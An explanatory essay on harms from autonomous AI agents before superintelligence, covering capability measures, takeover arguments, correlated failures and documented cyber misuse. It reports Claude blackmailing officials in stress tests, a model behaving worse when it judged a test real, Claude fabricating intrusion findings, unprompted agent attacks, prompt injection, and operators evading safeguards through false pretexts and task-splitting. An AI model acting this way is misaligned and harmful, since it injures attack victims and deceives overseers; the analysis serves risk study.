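# Risks from Autonomous AI Agents Before Superintelligence

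## What digital agents are and which period is meant

A digital agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software, accounts and networks, without approval of each step. Companies began to market such systems in late 2024, and by 2026 agents were writing code, running experiments and dealing with customers. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. A separate question is how much harm agents could do before superintelligence exists, and through which channels their actions could lead to large-scale harm.

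### Agents, chatbots, scripts and robots

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. If someone asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, the chatbot lists a few and the person books one. An agent given the same request searches the airlines' sites, logs in to an account and buys the ticket. A fixed script can buy a ticket too, but a programmer wrote every step beforehand, and the script breaks when the airline redesigns its page. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by the Washington think tank CNAS, also distinguishes traditional software, which executes predefined instructions, from agents, which interpret what they receive and select their own actions. Unlike a robot, a digital agent has no body, but it can reach physical things over a network. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts physical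 infrastructure among the things agents can interact with.

Industry uses the word "agent" much more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found people applying it to everything from a single prompt and response to multi-step customer support. They proposed five levels, ordered by how much the model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Above that, a "router" picks between paths that programmers wrote, and a "tool call" system chooses a tool and its inputs. A "multi-step agent" decides which step comes next and whether to continue. At the highest level, a "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code.

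The definition of a digital agent fits the last two levels. It excludes a router, such as a language model that reads each complaint a phone company receives and sends it to billing or repairs. The router acts thousands of times a day without anyone's approval, but it makes only one choice per complaint and pursues no goal from one complaint to the next.

Some philosophers would object to calling these programs "agents". Mitchell and colleagues note that philosophy commonly explains an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires, which AI systems are not known to have. The definition does not require beliefs or desires, only behavior that can be observed from outside. In the sense that matters for harm, a program pursues a goal if it picks steps that bring some result closer and tries another way when the first one fails.

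### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does between human checks. An agent that buys office chairs for a small firm might start by drafting emails to suppliers, which the manager reads and sends herself. A bad draft wastes a minute of her time. Then she lets the agent send the emails and looks through the outbox in the evening, so a mistake such as leaking the budget can reach forty suppliers before she sees it. Later the agent also negotiates the price, accepts the terms and pays from the company's account, and the firm already owns the chairs when she reads the statement at the end of the month.

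The underlying model may be the same in each case. Capability and autonomy are separate, so a firm can limit an excellent agent to writing drafts or let a poor one spend with the company card. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the agent that sends and the agent that pays could share a level, since in both cases people decide which tools are available and the system decides when and how to use them. The scale measures control over the program but not how long the manager leaves the agent unsupervised.

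A human check meaningfully limits an agent's autonomy only if the person could notice a mistake and stop it. A manager who approves two hundred of her agent's emails an hour without reading them has given it almost as much autonomy as if she let it send them without approval.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risk to people grows as they give up more control, and oppose building fully autonomous agents at all. But the benefit grows too, because each check takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. CNAS expects that without good security frameworks, adoption will either stall under too much caution or move too fast until a serious breach forces a correction.

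### How capable agents are in late 2026

The best-known yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs the AI agent six times on each task. Then it fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

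p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the task's length, h the 50% horizon, and b a number that says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which p reaches 0.8, and it comes to h divided by 4^(1/b).

METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR itself calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. At 80% reliability, the horizon is about four hours, according to the technology writer Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

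A fourfold gap makes b equal to 1, so the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. The same curve gives a success rate of about 94% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 64-hour tasks. It also implies a 99% horizon of roughly ten minutes, but METR publishes no 99% horizon and says it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

The 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would help only with the tasks that had mixed results, raising the share it can solve to around two thirds. An attacker who can tolerate many failures gets close to that higher share, while a firm whose agent pays invoices has to accept the average.

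Newer models have since come out, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi lists among the releases of November 2026 in *AI #195*. Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models have a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this figure from another index of capability. METR published its own update, with longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that the models are weak in judgment. When METR asked models to design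 new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis and included the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems, while beyond 30 minutes the difficulty climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

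The larger doubt is how well agents do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam uses such company data to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas METR's chart shows horizons of hours.

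METR would expect some gap, because its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and its human testers take longer than someone who already knows the project. Naam answers that the testers' lack of context accounts for a tenfold difference at most, whereas horizons extrapolated from general capability scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. His comparison is also weak, because the tasks and the ways of judging success differ. Still, an agent of late 2026 seems to handle most well-specified software jobs of a few hours and fail at about half of an AI laboratory's real ones.

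### The transition period and its vague edges

The transition period is the time from the first widely used capable agents to the arrival of superintelligence, if it arrives. Its start depends on what counts as "widely" and "capable". SIPRI's essay describes agents that manage calendars, book flights and review literature. By March 2026 CNAS was describing extended autonomous operation as increasingly common, and in October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. The period has plainly begun inside AI companies, but someone who looks at an ordinary accounting office could put the start later.

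The far edge is worse. "Far exceeds" and "nearly every" have no agreed thresholds, and Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, points out that people who argue about dates often have different milestones in mind. One is AI that fully automates AI research, another is AI that can do every digital task, and the two could come years apart. (Forecasts for any of them vary widely too.)

Some researchers doubt that the period will have a clear end, and the measurements lend support to their view. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If this variation persists, an AI system could surpass every programmer long before it matches a good negotiator, and the period would end at different times for different skills.

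The opposing view is that AI good enough at AI research would soon fix its own weaknesses, and the period would end within months. Which view is right depends largely on whether progress in work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, carries over to work where success is slow or hard to confirm. METR's result on judgment is somewhat weak evidence against a quick carry-over, since it covers fast-changing systems at only one point in time.

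The start and end of this period are vague, but that does little to weaken claims about the middle of it. Agents that work for hours on real accounts already exist and superintelligence does not, so we can ask what may go wrong in between without settling either date.

### Three levels of harm

Ordinary harm is harm that people and institutions absorb with existing means, such as insurance, courts and backups. An agent that deletes a company's customer database does ordinary harm, even if the company goes out of business. A catastrophe is harm that would take a country or the world years to recover from, such as an attack by agents that left a country without most of its electricity for months. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

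Catastrophic and existential risks differ more in whether humanity can recover than in how many people die. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove might kill far fewer people and still be existential. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that within six months the world will face a disaster with very many deaths or the overthrow of a government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, calls such a short timescale an outlier even among people who worry about AI. Either event would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the world could never recover, which nobody could know at the time.

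### Four sources of harm

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an agent to cause harm. For example, a thief might hide instructions in a web page so that a company's agent sends him customer files when it reads the page. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

In a malfunction, the agent fails at its job and causes harm that nobody wants. SIPRI imagines several agents running a laboratory experiment on dangerous pathogens. The agents fail to coordinate on the safety rules, and a pathogen escapes.

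An agent with misdirected aims works competently towards something its owners never wanted. In controlled stress tests that SIPRI describes, Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail company officials while pursuing harmless-looking business goals, and agent incidents in 2026 raised the same concern outside the laboratory. A more capable agent would have avoided the malfunction that let the pathogen escape, but greater capability makes misdirected aims more dangerous because it would also make the agent better at blackmail.

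The last source of harm is the combined effect of many uses that are each reasonable. In the "flash crash" of 2010, high-frequency trading programs reacted to one another and helped push down US stock prices for about 15 minutes, though each firm had its reasons for trading as it did. This kind of harm does not require advanced AI, since those programs followed known rules and were hardly agents in the sense used here.

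Real cases can involve more than one of the four. SIPRI describes two states whose attacking and defending cyber agents each learn that aggression works, until they drive a conflict that neither government chose. The attack is misuse, and the escalation is a combined effect. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company can screen its customers for misuse and test its own model for faults and misdirected aims, but it cannot find out alone how its agents will behave among everyone else's. SIPRI knows of no framework that requires or enables AI laboratories to test this jointly.

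## The argument that great harm does not require superintelligence

Some writers think that agents could cause a catastrophe well before superintelligence exists. Their case comes down to four premises:

1. Human-level skill is enough for some catastrophes if many copies of it work fast and in coordination.
2. Competition leads firms and governments to put agents to work before the agents are reliable.
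3. Defences and institutions adapt more slowly than agents spread.
4. The transition period lasts long enough for this to matter.

If all four hold, agents pose a real risk of catastrophe during the transition period. This does not mean that a catastrophe is likely, or that humanity could not recover from one. Some routes to catastrophe do not depend on all four. For example, an attacker whose agents do exactly what he tells them could cause one even if every firm waited to deploy its own agents until they were reliable.

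### Karnofsky's copying argument

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who later joined Anthropic, argued that AI systems would need only human-level skill to defeat humanity. He set aside why they might turn against people and asked what would happen if they did. He assumed that around 2036 a developer builds a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, but nothing more. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it.

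Karnofsky put the training at about 10^30 operations and the running of one copy at about 10^14 operations per second. Dividing one by the other gives

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

of work by a single copy. With the computing power that went into training, the developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, which might bring their number into the billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the Internet.

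*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes a similar "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Karnofsky's version is more relevant here because it does not assume that level of ability.

His result is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. If each copy took a hundred times more computation to run, there would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post about AI that matches people at most mental work, explains why the number of copies matters. A hundred million such systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, would nearly double the US workforce. If they were so expensive that only a few could run, the world would hardly change at first.

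The research group Epoch AI made a comparable estimate for OpenAI. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so this output would equal that of 80 million workers. However, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a METR task that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that GPT-5 can already do.

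The supply of AI hardware has grown since. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Something like Karnofsky's numbers may therefore be possible nine years early, though the agents would be spread across the world's AI chips rather than controlled by one developer.

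Agents are not yet as skilled as the ones Karnofsky had in mind. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out and 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of the six models tested on Epoch's own work tasks met its standard for an employee. A hundred million copies of an agent that fails at five projects out of six could still be dangerous if the few things they do well include something like breaking into computers.

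Other critics doubt that the copies could work together. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within a year or so, though its author finds an AI takeover plausible and thinks that conclusion does not depend on such numbers. *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* objects that Karnofsky's copies seem to have a central body that keeps an up-to-date model of the world and directs everyone's actions. It argues that developing that ability would probably set off alarms.

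Karnofsky states as an assumption that the copies would coordinate, and suggests that they could email each other. Email would let them communicate, but they would also have to keep to a joint plan for months while people tried to find them. This is a serious gap in the argument that AIs could defeat all of humanity. It matters less for a smaller catastrophe, such as a long blackout of one country, which would take fewer agents. A person could also coordinate the agents by giving them all the same order.

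### Henchmen and their masters

In April 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that the most dangerous AI systems of the near future would mostly follow other people's plans, unlike Karnofsky's copies, which have their own. He was commenting on *"What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson* (Panickssery, 2023), a forum post that excerpts an essay by Hanson, an economist. Miller thought Hanson saw AI either as a controllable tool or as a being with its own interests. Miller expected the trouble to come from systems in between, with enough autonomy to take powerful actions on someone's behalf but not enough wisdom to do it well. He compared them to the henchmen in crime thrillers, who are strong and over-literal and often create more problems than they solve.

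In Miller's example, a government in a crisis orders its cyberwarfare agent to "degrade nation B's ability to inflict damage on nation A". The leaders add whatever limits they think of in the rush. The agent follows those limits exactly and attacks everything else it can reach, including dams, airports, power plants and traffic control. Within hours nation B is in chaos and millions are dead, and nation B then releases its own agent.

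Miller considers such scenarios much more likely in the next decade or so than a takeover by an AI that rapidly improves itself. He supports this with a story rather than data, and the story requires an odd mix of abilities. The agent can break into almost any control system but does not grasp that its government would not want millions dead. A system that capable might well understand its orders better. But frightened leaders who are short of time may give an order that permits the attack, in which case better understanding would not help.

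AI agents may enable a catastrophe even if they never seek power themselves. Suppose an intelligence service has agents that are excellent at breaking into networks but have no aims beyond carrying out their current order. Its officers choose the targets, decide when to lie low and keep the operation hidden from parliament. They could use the agents to take over a government.

*Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* quotes a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who looks for danger in AI systems with three properties: advanced ability at tasks that bring power, planning towards objectives, and a reasonably accurate idea of what gaining power would achieve. In the intelligence service, the machines supply the ability, while the officers make the plans and understand what power would achieve. If it is enough for the people and machines to have these properties between them,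 the danger could arrive before any agent has plans of its own. But the officers also limit the danger, since they can direct only so many operations at once, and any of them may refuse to take part or tell outsiders.

### An illustrative failure rate

Agents could also do serious harm with no attacker and no bad order, just because there are so many of them. Take some invented numbers. A million agents each take 100 consequential actions a day, and one action in a billion causes a severe failure, such as cutting off a town's water for a day. In a year the agents take

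1,000,000 × 100 × 365 = 36.5 billion

actions, so they cause about 37 severe failures, or one every ten days. Each agent is extremely reliable by human standards. A person who took 100 such actions a day would need about 27,000 years to get through a billion.

The result is only as reliable as the assumed failure rate. One severe failure per ten million actions would mean 3,650 a year, while one per trillion would mean one every 27 years. Measuring rates this low directly would require observing billions of actions.

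The average also leaves out whether the failures happen separately or together. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow a simple model from insurance in which the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of events in a year and each Z is the size of one event. If events arrive at random at a steady rate, the average total is the average of N times the average of Z. The variance, a measure of how widely the total swings from year to year, is the average of N times the average of Z².

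Now suppose that all the agents run the same model, and that a rare condition, such as a faulty update, makes a thousand of them fail at once. If this happens only once in 27 years, the chance of failure per action is still one in a billion.

| | Separate failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures per event | 1 | 1,000 |
| Events per year | 36.5 | 0.0365 |
| Average severe failures per year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
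| Standard deviation | 6 | 191 |
| Chance of a year with no severe failure | almost zero | 96% |
| Chance per year of 1,000 failures at once | almost zero | 3.6% |

Grouping the failures together increases the harm, even though the average is still the number of actions times the chance that each one fails. When one town loses its water every ten days, its neighbours can send tankers and engineers. If a thousand towns lose water on the same day, there are not enough tankers, and a problem that would have lasted a day may last for weeks. Correlated failure of this kind also makes the agents look safer than they are, since 96 years in 100 pass without an incident.

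A thousand failures at once is an extreme assumption. If only a tenth of severe failures came from shared faults, an event of that size would happen about once in 274 years. There is some evidence that agents make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when models from two different laboratories both fail a task, they share at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Buying agents from several suppliers may therefore give less protection than expected. But this is a vendor's own test of how agents apply company policies, and a shared misreading of an office rule is weak evidence that agents would cause a thousand disasters at once.

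### Intelligence is not power

A common objection to the first premise is that intelligence alone does not let anyone do much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists what else a system may need: autonomy, resources, decision-making authority, and coordination with people or other systems. For example, a chatbot with a brilliant plan to corner the wheat market has no money, no trading account and no one to act for it.

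Agents, however, are given many of these things so they can do their work. A firm that wants an agent to buy chairs has to give it a way to pay for them. Lacking a body does not limit agents much either. Amodei points out that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met, and Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit human allies and operate robots remotely.

In one way, the objection supports the argument. If harm depends on access and authority as much as on intelligence, a mediocre agent that controls a region's water supply may be more dangerous than a highly intelligent agent with no access to such systems. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that systems with fairly limited abilities can have serious effects if they are widely used or play a critical role.

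People can also take power back from an agent, often just by switching it off. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, this works only if people notice the problem in time, can reach the places where the activity is happening, and can stop it without creating a greater danger. A hospital can easily switch off an agent that writes its newsletter, but it may not dare to switch off one that has managed all its drug orders for three years if the staff who used to do that work have left.

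### Firms have reasons to be careful

Competition might not push unreliable agents into use, because many of an agent's mistakes hurt the firm that uses it, which loses customers and may end up in court. In the essay that Panickssery excerpts, Hanson argues that AI systems have roughly the values that their makers and customers choose, and that these people see how the systems behave and test them in unusual situations. He thinks it quite unlikely that owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable, powerful AI would miss a radical change in its goals.

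In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one participant replies that rigorous software testing is rare outside fields such as chip design, medicine and aerospace, and that software keeps failing even in those fields. The participant adds that some of the best testing techniques from those fields are hard to apply to machine-learning models. Another participant answers that businesses track revenue in great detail and would quickly notice if unhappy customers were leaving.

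Losing customers can alert a firm to frequent mistakes, but it is a poor warning of rare disasters. A firm with 1,000 agents, each taking about 100 actions a day, will soon find out if they get one order in twenty wrong. If they cause one severe failure per billion actions, the firm would wait 27 years on average for the first one. A thousand such firms would together have 37 severe failures a year, yet hardly any would learn of the danger from their own records. The firm responsible may not be harmed either, for example if the failure cuts off water to people who are not its customers.

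Testing before release can miss problems in a similar way. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, could recognise some of its safety evaluations as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it treat a test as real, it behaved worse.

But the savings are large. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 can do it. A firm whose rivals pay a tenth as much for the same work will find it hard to wait another two years for better agents. So competition probably pushes firms to use agents too early in jobs where failures are rare and mostly hurt outsiders. Clients still have good reason to hire people for work where agents fail often and obviously, as they do on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

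### Defenders get agents too

If criminals can use a million agents to search hospital software for security flaws, the software's makers can use agents to find and fix them first. More generally, many firms and governments will have agents, and the resulting balance of power might stop any one of them from doing enormous damage.

Karnofsky finds this a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI. He thinks it fails if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against them, because the defenders' own agents would then be working against them. His objection covers only AI that turns against its owners. It doesn't show that ordinary criminals would win, since the hospital's agents would still be working for the hospital.

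Amodei's broader reply is that humans vary enormously, while AI companies use similar training methods and most agents may come from a handful of underlying models. The defending agents could then have the same flaws as the attacking ones, or all fail at once. He adds that some technologies favour the attacker, so a few bad agents might do great damage despite many good ones. His general point does not settle whether this is true of cyberattacks, because that depends on the evidence about offence and defence.

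Speed of adoption may matter more than numbers. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper agents help both attackers and defenders, but a criminal can start using one the same day. A hospital has to find the money, check that the agent does not disrupt its equipment and get approval from several committees. These steps are reasonable, but the hospital is exposed while it completes them.

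Institutions do adapt eventually. Sienicki and Sienicki mention aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance, which all developed standards and regulators for their hazards. They describe the problem with AI as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

between what AI systems can do at time t and what people can do to monitor and restrain them. If the first grows faster, the gap widens even while institutions improve. But no agreed scale exists for either quantity, so nobody can calculate the gap, and a wider gap is not necessarily an unsafe one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect diffusion to be slow enough for institutions to have time.

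The comparison with aviation has a weakness. Airlines became safer partly by investigating crashes, each small enough for the industry to survive and learn from. With the shared fault in the table, there is nothing to investigate in most years, and the first accident consists of a thousand simultaneous failures.

### A harmful mechanism is not yet a catastrophe

AI agents can cause damage through mechanisms such as a shared fault or an order taken too literally. The best objection to the whole argument may be that evidence for such a mechanism is often good, but evidence that it would lead to catastrophe is thin.

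In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. This was a correlated failure on a worldwide scale, but it was not a catastrophe, because most of the machines were working again within days. A similar fault in agents would become a catastrophe only if something prevented the recovery.

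Sienicki and Sienicki describe how agents could cause great harm without superintelligence. If agents help run a power grid, a fault in them could cause a blackout. Communications depend on electricity, and deliveries of food and fuel depend on communications. If the telephones fail, repair crews cannot coordinate and the blackout lasts longer, which disrupts the telephones further. Mathematical models of linked networks produce such cascades, but applying them to a real country requires knowing which systems depend on which, and whether backup generators, manual controls and independent suppliers would still work. The danger would be greater if the repair crews relied on the same agents as the grid.

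For a catastrophe to be existential, humanity must also never recover from it. If a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and humanity then had a 95% chance of recovering, the existential risk by this route would be 0.5%. (These numbers are invented too.) Sienicki and Sienicki agree that serious harm does not require superintelligence, but find that this alone does not show that moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe.

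Defenders can reply that we shouldn't expect past data to show the whole sequence. Carpenter and colleagues warn against inferring future risks only from past experience. US law already requires insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never occurred, including a radioactive car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, in which one group writes detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. They expect this to restrain both excessive pessimism and complacency, because a vague fear must be spelled out as a specific series of events before underwriters can price it.

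Whether a mechanism can run its full course also depends on how much time it has. A blackout may spread in hours, but a country would take years to become so dependent on agents that it could not restore power without them. Amodei thinks that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help. If superintelligence followed soon afterwards, that dependence might not have time to develop first. A deliberate attack requires much less preparation and could still happen in that time.

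A longer period gives rare events more chances to happen. With the shared fault, the probability of a thousand failures at once is 3.6% in one year but 31% over ten, assuming nothing else changes, though something probably would. One reader commenting on *The Problem*, an essay about the danger of superintelligence, points out that if AI systems roughly as capable as people exist for several years first, superintelligence will be developed in a crucially different world. Those systems could help people prepare for it, or they could already have done damage that makes preparation harder.

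## People using agents to attack

Misuse is the deliberate use of an agent to cause harm, and the attacker does not have to own the agent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, causing it to leak the vendor's access keys for several AI services. Misuse does not include attacks that agents carry out without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

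### Advice and delegation

An attacker who delegates to an AI agent doesn't have to do the work himself. A thief who asks a chatbot how to break into a dentist's booking system still has to carry out the break-in, then start again with the next dentist. He could instead give an agent a list of four hundred dentists and leave it to attack their systems unsupervised.

Writing malicious software falls in between. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of them used AI to make tools for attacks. This saves attackers some programming, but they may still have to run the attacks themselves. Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out less for their technical skill than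 for their orchestration, meaning how well they get AI systems to carry out a whole operation.

Delegation changes the number of attacks more than their novelty. Suppose a group has H hours of skilled human work a year and an attack takes h of them. If agents do a share s of the work, the group can carry out

N = H / (h × (1 − s))

attacks a year. With s at 80% the number rises fivefold, and with s at 90% it rises tenfold. The formula assumes that human time is the only limit and that the agents work as well as the people they replace.

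Human time has often limited what attackers can do. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites an analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, Russian cyber operators had used up their initial technical resources and fallen back on much cruder, more opportunistic methods. A state with enough agents might have kept up more sophisticated attacks for longer.

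Agents give attackers more labour, but not necessarily new methods. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were mostly exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale. But some discoveries mainly take patient searching, which agents can do around the clock. One group that Anthropic investigated had agents examine network equipment and got more than a dozen possible "zero-days", flaws unknown to the manufacturer, in a month.

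### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state and estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

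The operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve a break-in, the use of stolen passwords or the final choice of what to take. To get past Claude's training against harmful behaviour, they claimed to work for security firms and split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate.

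In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on getting into a system, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At these rates, one person could supervise about 20 to 30 such jobs at once.

The real number was probably lower, since Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret. The operators had to check all its results, which took up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

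The campaign is good evidence that a state can delegate most of the work of an intrusion to AI agents, but weaker evidence of how much damage this does. Anthropic estimated the figure of 80 to 90% from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and outsiders cannot easily check it. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the operation's impact is unknown. It adds that the agents exploited existing gaps, such as unpatched systems or default passwords, and did not make strong security controls obsolete.

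### Criminal and state attacks since then

In December 2025, an unidentified person began using Claude to break into Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli company that investigated the breach, told Bloomberg that the intruder took about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Some of the bodies Gambit named denied being breached. Trend Micro, a security company, tracked a different group whose agent moved through its victims' networks and kept a folder of notes on each victim.

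By September 2026, Anthropic had found the 2025 campaign's method in use among every class of attacker it investigated. A hacktivist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Whenever a security product detected its malware, the group's agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it.

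Anthropic also traced attacks on about fifty organisations to a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates. It concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it. A government that finds a sophisticated intrusion in its defence ministry can't assume another government is responsible, which makes it harder to decide how to respond.

Criminals have sped up too. In one case, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from Google's September report, in which an attacker took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials.

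Google said in that report that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published ten weeks later on 16 November, reports such use and describes a shift from basic prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. One of these systems, exploit_agent, compared software before and after security updates, identified the flaws the updates had fixed, and built attacks on those flaws without a person directing each step. ynet's *גוגל* (2026), an Israeli news article, reports that exploit_agent's operators probably spoke Russian and used it against French media, entertainment and education sites.

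Satter reported another case for Reuters that month in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say*. The Singaporean company CloudSek found that hackers had used Hermes, an openly available agent framework, to steal more than 2,000 documents related to national security from Tajikistan. The hackers started scouting in mid-August and broke into the government's document system a couple of weeks later. The agent planned and ran the attacks, kept notes and wrote reports. CloudSek linked the hackers to Kazakhstan partly by their working hours and internet connection. Neither government immediately commented.

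CloudSek caught the hackers because they accidentally left a server open to the internet. More careful attackers may never appear in such reports. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and attackers who run an open model on their own machines have no AI company watching them. On the other hand, Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones rather than typical misuse, and most of these companies sell AI or security products. The reports are much better evidence of what attackers can do with agents than of how often they do it.

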